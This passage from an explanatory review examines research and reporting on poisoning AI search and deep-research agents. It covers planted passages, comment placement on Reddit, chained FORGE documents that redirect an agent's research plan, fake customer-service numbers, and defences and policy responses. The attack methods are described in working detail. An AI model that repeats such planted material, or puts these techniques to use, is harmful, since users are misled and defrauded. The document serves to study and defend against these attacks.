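Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, argue that attacks like these look stronger in papers than they would be in practice. Most RAG systems split documents into chunks before storing them, and splitting a planted passage can weaken both halves. Users also phrase their questions in ways the attacker didn't expect. In tests with false facts, rewording the questions reduced the earlier attacks' success by 40% to 50%.

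Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write planted texts that survive cutting and rewording. The attacker chooses which questions to target but can't inspect or query the system. With one planted text of about 30 words per question, the share of negative answers to ProCon questions rose from 6% to 60% on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two other attacks, FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, raised it to 10% at most.

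These percentages measure sentiment, which can differ from stance. For example, an answer that favours banning a weedkiller because it poisons dogs supports the ban in negative words. The comparison with the older attacks is also somewhat uneven, because Hu's team trained its text generator to produce negative sentiment, while the older attacks aimed at stance. The jump from 6% to 60% shows that one short text can change the tone of most answers, but it doesn't show how many answers changed stance.

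Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiscourseFlip*, spread their documents over many related questions. Someone who wants people to believe in an AI stock bubble, for instance, could target the answers about Microsoft's shares or the dot-com crash instead of the question about the bubble itself. The researchers took 40 topics, with an average of 146 related questions each, and added ten documents per topic. Yang's team had added up to seven documents for five questions, so this attack used far fewer documents per question. The attacker again had no access to the retriever or the model, and tested drafts on substitutes.

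The results depended heavily on the retriever. With BGE, from the same family as the retriever Yang's team used, a planted document reached the model for 44% of the questions when the attacker aimed to promote the topic and 39% when the attacker aimed to discredit it. On Llama 3.1 8B, 27% and 33% of the answers, respectively, moved towards the attacker's side. With Qwen-Embedding, a stronger retriever, planted documents reached the model for 16% and 13% of the questions, and 12% and 14% of the answers moved.

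Part of this movement is noise. In the last of these cases, 13.7% of answers moved, although only 13.4% had a planted document to draw on. When Gong and colleagues re-tested two older attacks, PoisonedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, with the stronger retriever, the planted texts reached the model for about 1% of the questions, yet 4% to 6% of the answers still moved in the intended direction. The average stance barely changed, which suggests that about as many answers moved the other way. The real effect of DiscourseFlip with this retriever is therefore probably several points lower than 12% to 14%.

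With BGE, the two older attacks moved 8% to 15% of the answers. This is a harsh test for PoisonedRAG, which targets one question at a time but here had only ten documents for about 146 questions. The models also aren't the ones people normally use. Gong's reference list points to "abliterated" versions of Llama and Qwen, modified so that they rarely refuse requests. The standard versions might be more cautious on political topics.

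### Why the model follows its documents

Developers build RAG systems so that models answer from retrieved documents instead of from what they learned in training. As Yang and colleagues point out, the more faithfully a model follows the documents, the more of their stance appears in its answer. Their prompt required the model to use only the five documents and did not allow it to refuse or call them insufficient. A public product can add a caution or use the model's own knowledge, so its answers may shift less.

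Retrieved documents change the answers of larger models a little less. Naphade tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, measuring how far retrieved documents changed the probability that each model gave to "yes" on contested questions. On the fitted curve, the change falls from about 18 percentage points for the smallest model to about 12 for the largest. Model size explains less than half of the variation between the models. Asking models to reason step by step before answering changed the probabilities by less than half a point on average, so it offered no protection in this test.

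The small number of slots magnifies the effect. If retrieval in Yang's experiment had picked documents on the topic at random, the additions, at 18.9% of those documents, would have filled 0.94 of the five slots. They filled 1.74 and 1.42. The paper doesn't explain why, but the new documents were all short and focused, while the human-written ones ran to as many as 361 words, and a retriever may rank focused texts as closer to a question. Suppose a model would normally receive two documents in favour, two against and one neutral. If two supporting documents replace the neutral one and one opposing document, the model receives four in favour and one against. Yang's proposed defence reserves slots for each side to prevent this kind of shift.

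Retrieving more documents increases the effect of planted text only up to a point. When Gong and colleagues raised the number of retrieved documents from one to nine, the share of questions with a planted document in the context grew from 17% to 42%. The average shift in stance peaked at seven documents and then fell, probably because the extra genuine documents diluted the planted text.

A planted document can reach the model's context without changing its answer. On factual questions from the Natural Questions test set, Lu and colleagues found a planted document ranked first for 90% of the questions with PoisonedRAG and 47% with their own attack. But on Llama 3 8B, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 32% of cases and theirs in 88%. The ranking figures are rough, since they also count documents planted for a different question. The attacks differed mainly in their writing. PoisonedRAG's text simply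 asserts the false answer, while Lu and colleagues' text claims that the accepted answer was once right, that new findings overturned it, and that a list of institutions now agrees on the new one. This account is invented, but it resembles the way real knowledge gets corrected.

### Does a model weigh the source or the repetition?

A careful reader would discount such a story if it came from an unknown website. Whether models do this depends on the information about the source in their input and how often the claim appears.

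In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. They attributed each table to an invented source so that prior knowledge of real sources could not affect the models' answers. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

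Repetition reversed this order. When two social media accounts gave the same table and a government agency contradicted them, all 13 models preferred the accounts' version, and the preference moved by 34 points on average. Two sources can be better evidence than one, so Schuster and colleagues tested whether the extra source or the repeated text caused the change. When they printed the table twice under one account's name, the preference still moved by 30 points. When they printed it once under both accounts' names, the preference moved by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version. The models were responding mostly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of accounts.

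Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases didn't restore the original order. The test was narrow, since the models had to choose between two equally plausible options without explanation, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. A stronger model writing a full answer might detect that two tables are identical.

Stronger models do not seem to be better judges of reliability, however. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a news site gave a different number and asked again. The 132 sites were real and varied in reliability and popularity. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models changed their answers only slightly more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. A site's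 popularity affected the models about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting numbers that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

This result probably differs from the clear ranking that Schuster's team found because the two experiments test different kinds of knowledge. A name like "Civil Registry" or a social media handle shows what kind of source it is, but telling apart two news sites with similar names requires knowledge of their records. The models' difficulty with this would probably help a planted page on a professional-looking site. The models tested may contain relevant information that they don't use by default, since simple instructions, such as to rate the source's reliability before answering, improved their judgement.

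In Naphade's experiment, paraphrases of one document changed more answers than distinct documents did. The models received only the documents' text, without web addresses or dates. Earlier documents influenced the answers more than later ones.

The amount of text from one source also matters. When Liu and colleagues expanded a record from 40 to 160 words by adding passages from the same source, the weight of the answer it supported rose by 3 to 30 percentage points. That can be reasonable, since a longer text may contain more evidence. But in another test, they wrote four texts in different styles from one invented product campaign. The effect of presenting these texts as one record or as four varied from model to model.

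### From a test collection to the web

All these experiments put the planted text directly into a collection or the model's context. On the web, a search engine first has to find a page, store it and rank it above its competitors. Gong's team came closest to real conditions by gathering about 680,000 passages through the Brave search engine. But they added their own documents afterwards, so those documents never had to rank well in Brave's results.

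Some test collections are tiny. For the Natural Questions set, Lu and colleagues indexed 115 to 127 of the original 2.7 million passages and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of what the retriever could find was false. They warn against treating their success rates, which reached 91% on this set, as results for the full collection. Their lowest rates, 61% to 63%, came from a set with more than 9,000 genuine passages, although those questions also differed in other ways.

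The poisoning share depends on how many pages already discuss a topic. If 1,000 pages already discuss a question, a sponsor needs to add about 233 to reach a share of 18.9%. In a data void, a topic with few reliable pages, one page added to three makes up 25%. A test on well-known controversies may therefore overstate the danger for those controversies and understate it for a new product or a little-known local politician. The calculation is only a rough guide because a search engine doesn't sample pages at random, and a few highly ranked pages can affect an answer more than hundreds that the engine never retrieves.

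Planted material can reach AI search answers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that AI search systems on the live web cited posts from platforms where anyone can publish. But citing a post doesn't necessarily mean that it changed the answer's stance. A research agent that searches repeatedly may find more pages that oppose a planted one, or it may follow the planted page further.

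Yang, Gong, Hu and Lu all tested systems they had built themselves, and none measured the stance of a public product before and after text was planted. That would be difficult to measure well because public systems change their sources from one run to the next. The DiscourseFlip results also show that 4% to 6% of answers can drift towards the target even when the system can retrieve almost no planted text. On a public system, a shift as small as the one from two documents per topic would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

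## How does planted material reach the system, and who plants it for money?

On the open web, an outsider has to get planted text in front of the system, usually without knowing the user's question or controlling the ranking of the results. Luo and colleagues group attackers by how much they control, on a scale from C0, where the system makes a mistake without being attacked, to C6, where the attacker controls the search service or another of the agent's suppliers. Source contamination happens mostly at C1 to C3.

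### Publishing, adding and inserting

An attacker at level C1 can only publish their own pages. A weedkiller manufacturer can put a lawn advice site online in an afternoon, but search engines will rank it against every other page about lawns. In a data void, a new page has hardly any competition, so this level of control may be enough.

At level C2, the attacker adds text to someone else's pages, for example by commenting in a forum thread or editing a wiki. Pages that the public can write on are called user-generated content. Many of them already rank well, so a new comment benefits from the thread's ranking. But moderators may delete the comment, and it has to compete with everything else on the page.

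At level C3, the attacker puts entries directly into the list of results. Luo and colleagues mention doing this through advertising slots, compromised relays between the agent and the search engine, and malicious search tools. The attacker doesn't have to compete for ranking or get past moderators, but needs more money or skill than it takes to write a comment.

These levels matter for interpreting success rates, because an attacker at C3 can be fairly sure the system will receive the text, while a page published at C1 may never come up in a search. Luo and colleagues therefore want every attack experiment to state what the attacker controls and knows. They also report that none of the 34 studies in their survey tested a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial product. Most of the evidence about public products comes from journalists, security researchers and forum moderators,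 who describe cases but rarely measure rates.

### Different questions, the same pages

A research agent rewrites the question and runs many searches, but Zhang and colleagues found that on many topics these searches keep returning the same few pages. A single comment on one of those pages may therefore be enough to reach the agent.

The researchers put the same 176 questions to three openly available research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions fall into 11 clusters, each covering one topic, such as brunch in Detroit, dating apps for divorced men over 50, or how to cancel an internet contract with the American provider Xfinity. A language model had reworded the original questions, varying their syntax, formality and urgency. The agents received Google results through a commercial service.

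For each page u, they calculated its recurrence:

ρ_A(u; Q) = (number of questions in Q for which agent A retrieves u) / |Q|

Q is a cluster of questions, and |Q| is the number of questions in it. A page retrieved for every question in the cluster has a recurrence of 1. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners.

For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a public page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved 40 such pages, Co-STORM 54 and STORM 163. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 of them, so a single comment could reach users of both. Public platforms supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit.

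The number of recurring public pages retrieved varied greatly by topic. In the Xfinity cluster, STORM retrieved 48, probably because many people discuss their trouble with cancelling. For weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved more than one such page. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities and similar sites dominate those results. They chose topics where they expected user-generated content and where manipulation could do harm, so the averages don't apply to all questions.

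Commercial agents differ widely in how often they cite user-generated content. For the same 176 questions, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations pointed to such content, and one video about cancelling Xfinity accounted for 19 of them. OpenAI Deep Research cited it only three times out of 748. It may have read more than it cited, but outsiders can see only the citations. Zhang and colleagues also mention an industry analysis of more than 4 billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. OpenAI Deep Research may therefore behave quite differently from ordinary ChatGPT.

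### Thirteen words on one page

To test an attack at level C2, Zhang and colleagues picked the public page that each agent had retrieved most often for each topic. They had a language model write a short recommendation of an invented product, restaurant or service, and they placed a program between the agent and the search service. Whenever the agent retrieved the chosen page on its own initiative, the program added the recommendation to the text the agent received. The researchers left the live web unaltered because they considered it unethical to publish planted material there.

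All three agents normally see only a Reddit page's snippet, about 25 words long, because Reddit blocks their simple download requests. The main test added about 13 words to this snippet. The researchers recorded whether the agent received the altered text (exposure) and whether its report named the invented product (mention). No report named the product without exposure, so

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure).

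For Co-STORM, this gives 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, so about 31 in 100 reports recommended or at least named something that doesn't exist.

| Test | Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 13 words added to one snippet | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| About 130 words added to three full threads | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
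| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| Snippets, 460 supplement questions | Co-STORM | 21.5% | 46.5% | 10.0% |

The study's best-known figure, 38% to 51%, is the share of reports that named the product in runs where the agent received the altered snippet. The results tables and introduction make this clear, but the abstract describes it as the share of reports that cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat that description in their survey. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product, and 34% to 61% cited the altered page. The abstract also gives 30% to 53% as citation rates for an attack on an entire Reddit community. In the tables, these are mention rates for three altered threads, again counting only runs in which the agent received the altered text.

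Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received the page, but named the product in only about half of those reports. The page also contained genuine text, which the agent could cite without naming the product.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure is the main limit on the attack. This is true for Co-STORM's citations and for the supplement questions, where the agent received the planted text in only about a fifth of runs. But in the main test, all three agents were less likely to produce a mention after receiving the planted text than they were to receive it. Once an attacker has found a page that comes up often, the agent's judgement prevents more of the remaining mentions than chance variation in the search results does.

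Whether the agents repeated planted material after being exposed to it depended on the topic. When exposed, STORM named an invented roadside assistance service every time and Co-STORM did so in 67% of cases, but for an invented cryptocurrency the rates were 0% and 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models are less likely to accept an unknown currency. In the vacuum cleaner cluster, the two agents mentioned the planted product in less than a fifth of cases, perhaps because the user had asked about two named models and a third didn't fit the question. These rates come from few runs, since most clusters had only 11 questions.

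Planting more text increased mentions only up to the length of a normal sentence. In the Xfinity cluster, about 8 words led to a mention in 15% to 43% of exposed runs, depending on the agent. With about 21 words, the rate reached 100% in Co-STORM and 89% in STORM, and a passage of 131 words did no better. So a moderator looking for advertising would have to notice a single sentence.

The product also appeared more often when the researchers altered more pages, reaching 33% to 46% of all reports with three altered snippets instead of one. That result is the fair comparison for the full-thread test, which also used three pages. In the full-thread test, the agent received whole Reddit discussions, typically about 1,000 words long, with the planted passage at the end. Among runs where the agent saw the planted text, the mention rates were 9 to 12 percentage points lower than with three altered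 snippets, even though the planted passage was ten times as long. The genuine comments weakened the effect of the planted text but came nowhere near removing it.

### Invented supplements

The supplement test came after forum moderators had reported real attempts of this kind. Zhang and colleagues collected questions from Reddit communities about supplements, peptides (short chains of amino acids, some of which people inject for fitness or healing) and "biohacking". They kept only questions from people deciding whether to take a substance with little or no reliable evidence behind it. The planted text recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

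Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions and named the compound in 46 reports. In one example, it wrote that some users who had found a real medicine ineffective had switched to the invented one and got better results. Its only source for this was one made-up comment, but a reader would probably picture several patients.

The 10% rate is lower than the rate in the main test because the questions were more varied, so fewer of them led to the same page. It may still overstate the rate for supplement questions in general, because the questions came from Reddit posts and searches for such questions are likely to return Reddit pages.

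Several choices in the study favoured the attacker. The researchers chose the target page from the agent's earlier searches on the same questions, which a real attacker couldn't see. In the snippet tests, the planted words always appeared in the snippet, whereas a search engine might show a different part of the page. Nobody could delete the planted text, and the researchers didn't test how long such posts survive moderation. The model that wrote the reports, GPT-4o-mini, was small and old by 2026 standards, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

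Other choices in the experiment made the attack harder. The planted text came last on the page, and no fake accounts voted for it or replied to it. The figures therefore show what open agents do with planted text on a well-chosen page, but not how often this happens to users of ChatGPT or Gemini.

### A champion hot-dog eater

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested public products in February 2026. A search consultant, Lily Ray, had told him that companies were changing AI answers just by publishing blog posts. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wrote an article for his personal website, which has few visitors, about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place.

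Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took him 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating its claim that he was a hot dog eating champion. Of the systems he tried, only Anthropic's Claude did not. The accounts of the test don't explain why, but Claude may have discounted the page or failed to find it.

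This was a level C1 attack in an almost perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data show practically no searches for the topic. Nobody had written a competing page or had a reason to. The result resembles that of the experiment by Metales and colleagues, in which models readily accepted a single report about an invented person. It tells us little about topics like running shoes, where thousands of pages compete.

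Germain also published an article about fictional traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. His interviewer at Scientific American searched for the topic while they were recording, and the AI Overview described the officers and their routines. So the effect wasn't limited to searches Germain ran himself.

Katie Notopoulos, a rival reporter at *Business Insider*, tried to copy the trick by publishing an article in which she won a later contest in Paris, but the AI system she targeted still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks his claim had more support by then. Several blogs had repeated it, as had his own BBC article, which explained that it was false. If he is right, a correction can make a false claim look more widely accepted when a system picks up the claim without the denial. But this is his guess about one failed attempt, and search engines may have ranked her page lower for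 other reasons.

### Companies that rank themselves first

The commercial version of the hot-dog article is a company's list of the best products in its field, with its own at the top. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT used such a page in about 44% of cases when asked for the best product of some kind. He doesn't name the study, so the figure is only a rough indication. He also found AI answers that relied on a company's fake study of its own medical product, and others that took financial advice from sponsored articles. Companies published such pages before AI search, but readers could then see whose site they were on.

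In May 2026 the BBC returned to the subject and reported that similar tactics had affected answers about medical supplements and retirement money (summarised in Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). Ray told the BBC that users should assume someone is manipulating them until better systems exist.

Google revised its spam policy that same month. According to Search Engine Land, the policy had defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new definition also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported on 15 May that the company said it wanted to make clear the policy covers all of Google Search. According to Ticong, Google regards the change as clarifying rules it already enforced.

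Google says that sites that break its rules may rank lower in its results or disappear from them. Some of the rules fit source contamination well, such as those against producing large numbers of unoriginal pages to manipulate rankings and against spreading such pages over several sites to hide how many there are. A manufacturer that runs ten apparently unrelated sites about its weedkiller could violate both. The policy has no separate category for pages on which a company ranks itself first, so Google has to judge case by case whether they are manipulation or ordinary advertising.

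The penalties work better at level C1 than at level C2. Google can demote a manufacturer's website, but it is unlikely to remove Reddit from its results over one planted comment. Its rule against exploiting another site's reputation explicitly allows forums and comment sections. Google treats forum comments with optimised links as spam, but the planted sentences in Zhang's experiment needed no link.

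It is unclear whether the revision has reduced manipulation. The reports about it don't compare AI answers before and after the change, and PPC Land points out that Google has previously introduced spam rules before it could detect violations on a large scale. The policy also doesn't bind other companies, although an AI search system that gets its results from Google would benefit if Google demoted a bad page.

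Courts may give the companies a stronger reason to act. In the United States, the law known as Section 230 largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Germain argues that this protection may not apply when a company's own AI system writes the answer. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* mentions a German court ruling that Google can be liable for the content of AI Overviews.

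### Paid comments

Some companies now sell placement on other people's pages. 404 Media describes a firm called RedRover, which advertises that it places brands on Reddit to change AI search results. Marketers often call this AI-engine optimisation, another name for GEO. Zhang and colleagues mention case studies in which marketers claim that such work increased their clients' profits, but those marketers sell the service. The trade shows that companies will pay to influence AI answers, but not that they succeed.

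r/Biohackers is a Reddit community with roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. In late May 2026, its moderators stopped accepting new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, they said that companies were using the community to influence AI search, and that growing interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts had added to the problem.

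One of the moderators later gave 404 Media an example. An apparently ordinary user asked for advice about high cholesterol and attached screenshots from an app. After others commented, the user added a link to the app, supposedly because so many had asked for it. The moderator suspects that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments, but the article has no reply from the makers. The moderator eventually deleted the thread.

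The post would have been hard to recognise as planted at first, because nothing in it was advertising until the link appeared. Tingwei Zhang, one of the researchers behind the agent study, told 404 Media that planted comments are difficult to tell from real ones. Real people recommend restaurants too, and moderators can't ban recommendations just because an AI system might read them. His co-author Hal Triedman said that AI search systems in effect rely on volunteer moderators and Wikipedia editors to judge quality, and that they are already struggling with attempts to manipulate their sites.

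r/Biohackers still allows discussion of the restricted subjects in weekly collective threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). This gives moderators fewer places to watch. But anyone who can comment in those threads can still plant a sentence there, and a large thread that contains all the discussion of a subject might even rank well. None of the reports includes a count of planted posts, or of AI answers that repeat them, from before and after the restriction.

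Reddit told 404 Media that it has been finding and removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. It also warned brands that manipulation can backfire when users notice it. That risk may deter a company that cares about its reputation, but probably not someone selling a grey-market peptide under a name they can easily change.

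How well moderation works depends on the community. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that Reddit communities with well-established rules and institutions correct misinformation much more, while others consistently upvote low-credibility material. Moderation also failed on the Chinese Wikipedia, where one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade, until 2022.

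That editor was not selling anything, and neither was the Reddit user whose old joke about putting glue in pizza sauce appeared as advice in an AI Overview in 2024. Hoaxes and jokes reach AI systems by the same route as paid comments, and a moderator who sees only the text often can't tell which is which.

### False telephone numbers

Fraudsters use the same methods to plant contact details. In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described automated campaigns that do this. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the operators publish false customer service numbers for airlines, travel platforms and banks, in a form that gets past spam filters but that AI systems can still read.

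A traveller who wants to cancel a flight asks ChatGPT or Google for the airline's number and receives a planted one instead. The person who answers sounds professional and offers to help cancel the flight, but charges far more than the airline would. The caller may never realise anything was wrong, because the call centre offers to do what they asked for.

The researchers found active campaigns targeting 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Delta and Chase. Thousands of new posts appear every day, many of them on government and university websites. Posting there lets the operators use a public institution's reputation, just as a Reddit comment uses the position of a popular thread. Globes doesn't report what share of AI answers contained a false phone number or how many people called one, so the size of the damage is unknown.

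Lasker points out that people who have learned to distrust links in emails still trust a number that an AI system presents as fact, especially when several sources seem to confirm it. The operators can create those sources themselves by posting the same number in many places.

When the researchers reported their findings, nobody took responsibility. Most of the affected companies they contacted replied that no one had broken into their systems, so the problem was not theirs to solve. Google said that misleading AI answers fall outside its reward programme for security flaws. A model's answers vary from one query to the next, so OpenAI could not reproduce the results and closed the report.

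OpenAI's reason has some basis, because the sources behind an AI answer change between runs. But contamination will rarely appear consistently enough to meet OpenAI's standard. In Zhang's simulation, the invented product appeared in only 22% to 37% of reports, so someone who repeated a question once to check a complaint would usually have seen a report without the product.

Other frauds follow the same pattern. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported in June that Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, had found fake online shops in ChatGPT's answers. The shops' operators have less to lose than a manufacturer that plants praise for a real product, because if Google demotes one of their sites, they can open another under a new name.

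## What happens when the system plans its own research?

Planted material can do more to a deep-research agent than put a false telephone number in its answer, because the pages the agent reads early on influence its later searches. Suppose one of those pages blames a lawn's weeds on "weed debt", a condition its author made up. The agent may search for the term and find the author's other pages, which are the only ones that use it. It then has several sources, all by the same author, for an idea the user never asked about.

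### Does reading steer the next search?

Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) provide the largest set of field data on this loop in *Agentic Search in the Wild*. They analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to a research search service between June and December 2025. For each follow-up query, they checked whether the words added since the previous query appeared in pages the service had already returned. On average, 54% did. The share was 78% when the agent narrowed its query and 21% when it more or less repeated the previous one. Agents broadened their query in only 9% of steps, and nearly half of those steps were followed immediately by a narrower query, so an agent that has followed a planted lead may not move away from it soon.

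A word shared between a page and an agent's later search doesn't prove that the page caused the search. Pages about weeds mention herbicides, but an agent researching weeds would probably think of herbicides anyway. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) provides evidence against such influence. On a test with hard-to-find answers, agents took most of their new search directions from their own hypotheses. When they retrieved evidence for the right answer, they used it less than a third of the time. If agents ignore good leads this often, they may ignore planted ones too.

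But a model is unlikely to form a hypothesis about a term that someone has just invented. If "weed debt" appears in a query, the agent almost certainly read it somewhere. Experiments with planted material can therefore show the loop more clearly than search logs.

What an agent reads early in its research can also influence its final report. The three agents that Zhang and colleagues tested store their interim findings, trusted sources and past searches, and use them when writing the report.

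### How a planted argument takes over a sub-question

Pan and colleagues designed FORGE, published in July 2026, to exploit this loop. The attacker chooses a narrative, a set of false, biased or misleading claims to insert into the report. A language model drafts up to five documents, and a person checks that they are plausible.

Each document reasons step by step from a premise few people would dispute to its own claim, so the claim looks like a conclusion. Each one also adds a step to a larger argument and treats the earlier documents' conclusions as established findings, and the last one presents the narrative as what all the evidence points to. This creates apparent consensus in a form that is hard to spot, because the five documents make different claims and a check for copies would probably find nothing. *EcoGEO* (2026) describes a commercial variant in which the pages also link to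 each other, so an agent can move between them without another search.

The agent runs a first search before it plans its research. If the results include planted documents, one of its sub-questions may be based on their narrative. When the agent searches for that sub-question, the planted documents match it better than anything else on the web. The agent then summarises them and puts the summary in its report alongside its sound findings.

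In Pan and colleagues' main example, a user asked about the current status of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents argued that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and that sonofusion, which uses sound waves, was replacing it. The agent began to research sonofusion, and by the end, 77% of its sub-questions and 86% of the documents it retrieved were contaminated. The average result was much weaker than in this illustrative case.

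*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also redirected agents over several searches. It obtained the attacker's answer in 23% to 78% of cases, depending on the agent, the model and the question set, though the open models it tested are now old. The attack falls between contamination and prompt injection because its documents recommend the next search to the agent.

### PRISM, a measure of severity

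A long report can mention a planted claim once or build its whole argument on it, and a simple success rate would count both equally. Pan and colleagues therefore use a score called PRISM, for which they calculate the share of a report's claims that match the planted documents and give more weight to claims they expect to influence readers more.

| Type of claim | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
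| Factual | 4 | The product went on sale in 2019 |
| Prescriptive | 5 | Owners should treat their lawns in spring |
| Evaluative | 6 | This product works better than its rivals |
| Causal | 7 | Acid soil makes weeds spread |
| Framing | 8 | Weeds are really a soil problem |

A language model extracts 30 claims from the report and ten from each planted document. For each claim in the report, it then decides which type it is and whether it matches a planted one. A matching claim counts as infected. If w(c) is the weight of claim c, then

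PRISM = (sum of w(c) over the infected claims) / (sum of w(c) over all claims).

Suppose a report makes ten claims, of which six are factual, two causal and two framing. Their weights add up to 6 × 4 + 2 × 7 + 2 × 8 = 54. If one causal claim and one framing claim are infected, PRISM is (7 + 8) / 54, or 28%. A simple count would give two in ten, or 20%. If the two infected claims were factual instead, PRISM would be 8/54, or 15%.

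The matching seems reliable. People agreed with the model's verdict on infection for 95% of 300 claims. They agreed less often on what counts as a causal claim, in 68% of cases in a small sample and 84% in a larger one. Seven judge models gave average scores between 23.8% and 28.2% for the same ten reports. Other weightings changed the scores but not the overall pattern. None of these checks shows whether a report that scores 28% misleads people more than one that scores 20%.

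### More documents, or a different plan?

Pan and colleagues tested FORGE with 25 questions on gpt-researcher, an open-source agent. For each sub-question, they added the planted documents to real web results, ranked everything together and kept only as many documents as the search had returned, so a planted document had to replace a genuine one. The average PRISM was 26.4% with five planted documents per question and about 13% with one.

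Forecasting questions were the most vulnerable, at 35.1%, and comparisons of methods were the least, at 14.2%. A comparison makes the agent assess each option against stated criteria, so a story about why one of them has failed has less influence. Each category had only five questions, so the ranking is rough.

The researchers also tested the attack with parts removed, on ten of the questions. The full version scored 38.5%. It scored 27.9% without mutual support between the documents, and 20.6% when the reasoning inside each document was also removed. Both parts seem to help, but these ten questions were unusually favourable to the attack. If the scores come from the same runs as the main result, the attack averaged only about 18% on the other 15 questions.

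Extra planted documents could do harm by giving the agent more bad evidence or by changing the questions it asks. The most informative experiment separates these two effects. Pan and colleagues took the lists of sub-questions from runs with one and with five planted documents, then ran each fixed list with either one or five documents available.

| Source of the plan | One planted document available | Five planted documents available |
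|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Under the plan from the one-document run, adding four more planted documents changed nothing, because the plan didn't include the questions they addressed. The plan from the five-document run raised the score to 22.8% even when only one planted document was available. The extra documents helped the attacker only after the plan had changed. This didn't require most of the sub-questions to fit the narrative. In the ordinary runs, 22% of them did with one planted document and 30% with five.

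Pan and colleagues' defence fits this explanation. Root-query anchoring, which reminds the agent of the user's original question whenever it plans, lowered the score.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the agent. On the same ten questions, gpt-researcher scored 38.5%, another open agent, DeerFlow, scored 15.9%, and the search tool Perplexica scored 7.5%. Perplexica keeps fewer documents and filters them more strictly, so for some questions almost no planted text got through. The simulation also left out a real search engine's spam filters and its tendency to rank established sites higher, and Pan and colleagues regard their scores for web poisoning as an upper bound. The models in gpt-researcher, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024 and 2025. Because the planted narratives relied on invented evidence, the study doesn't show whether accurate but one-sided documents would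 redirect a plan as easily.

### Opinions that turn into facts

Pan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds of planning and searching the agent did, with three planted documents per question. The overall score stayed between 13% and 16%, but the infected claims, which were mostly open framing after one round, became increasingly factual from two rounds on.

In two examples, the same planted story looked more like a measurement after more rounds of research. On industrial policy, the report from a two-round run argued that a neutral market is a myth and that countries which believe in it make themselves vulnerable. Most readers would recognise this as an opinion. The report from a four-round run stated that government support for industrial clusters had raised patent output per worker by 250%. On solar cells, the shallower report described a broad shift away from a material called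 perovskite, while the deeper one described field tests in which perovskite panels had lost over 40% of their efficiency in eight months.

This probably happens because the system condenses earlier material in each round. Its summaries tend to drop an article's rhetoric but keep its figures and mechanisms, which the system then treats as established in the next round.

The steady score may understate the change. A framing claim counts twice as much as a factual one, so an attack that shifts from framing to factual claims has to infect more claims to keep the same score. In the example with ten claims, one causal and one framing claim contribute 15, and it takes four factual claims to contribute about as much (16).

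Pan and colleagues conclude that deeper research makes the attack less visible without making it less effective. That is true for someone who only reads the report, but a reader who checks it can catch a false factual claim more easily than a slanted frame. The 250% figure has to come from a study, and a search for that study should lead only to the planted page. The scores also vary between experiments for reasons other than depth. In the main experiment, three planted documents produced an average of about 24%, compared with 13% to 16% here.

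### Is early exposure the most dangerous?

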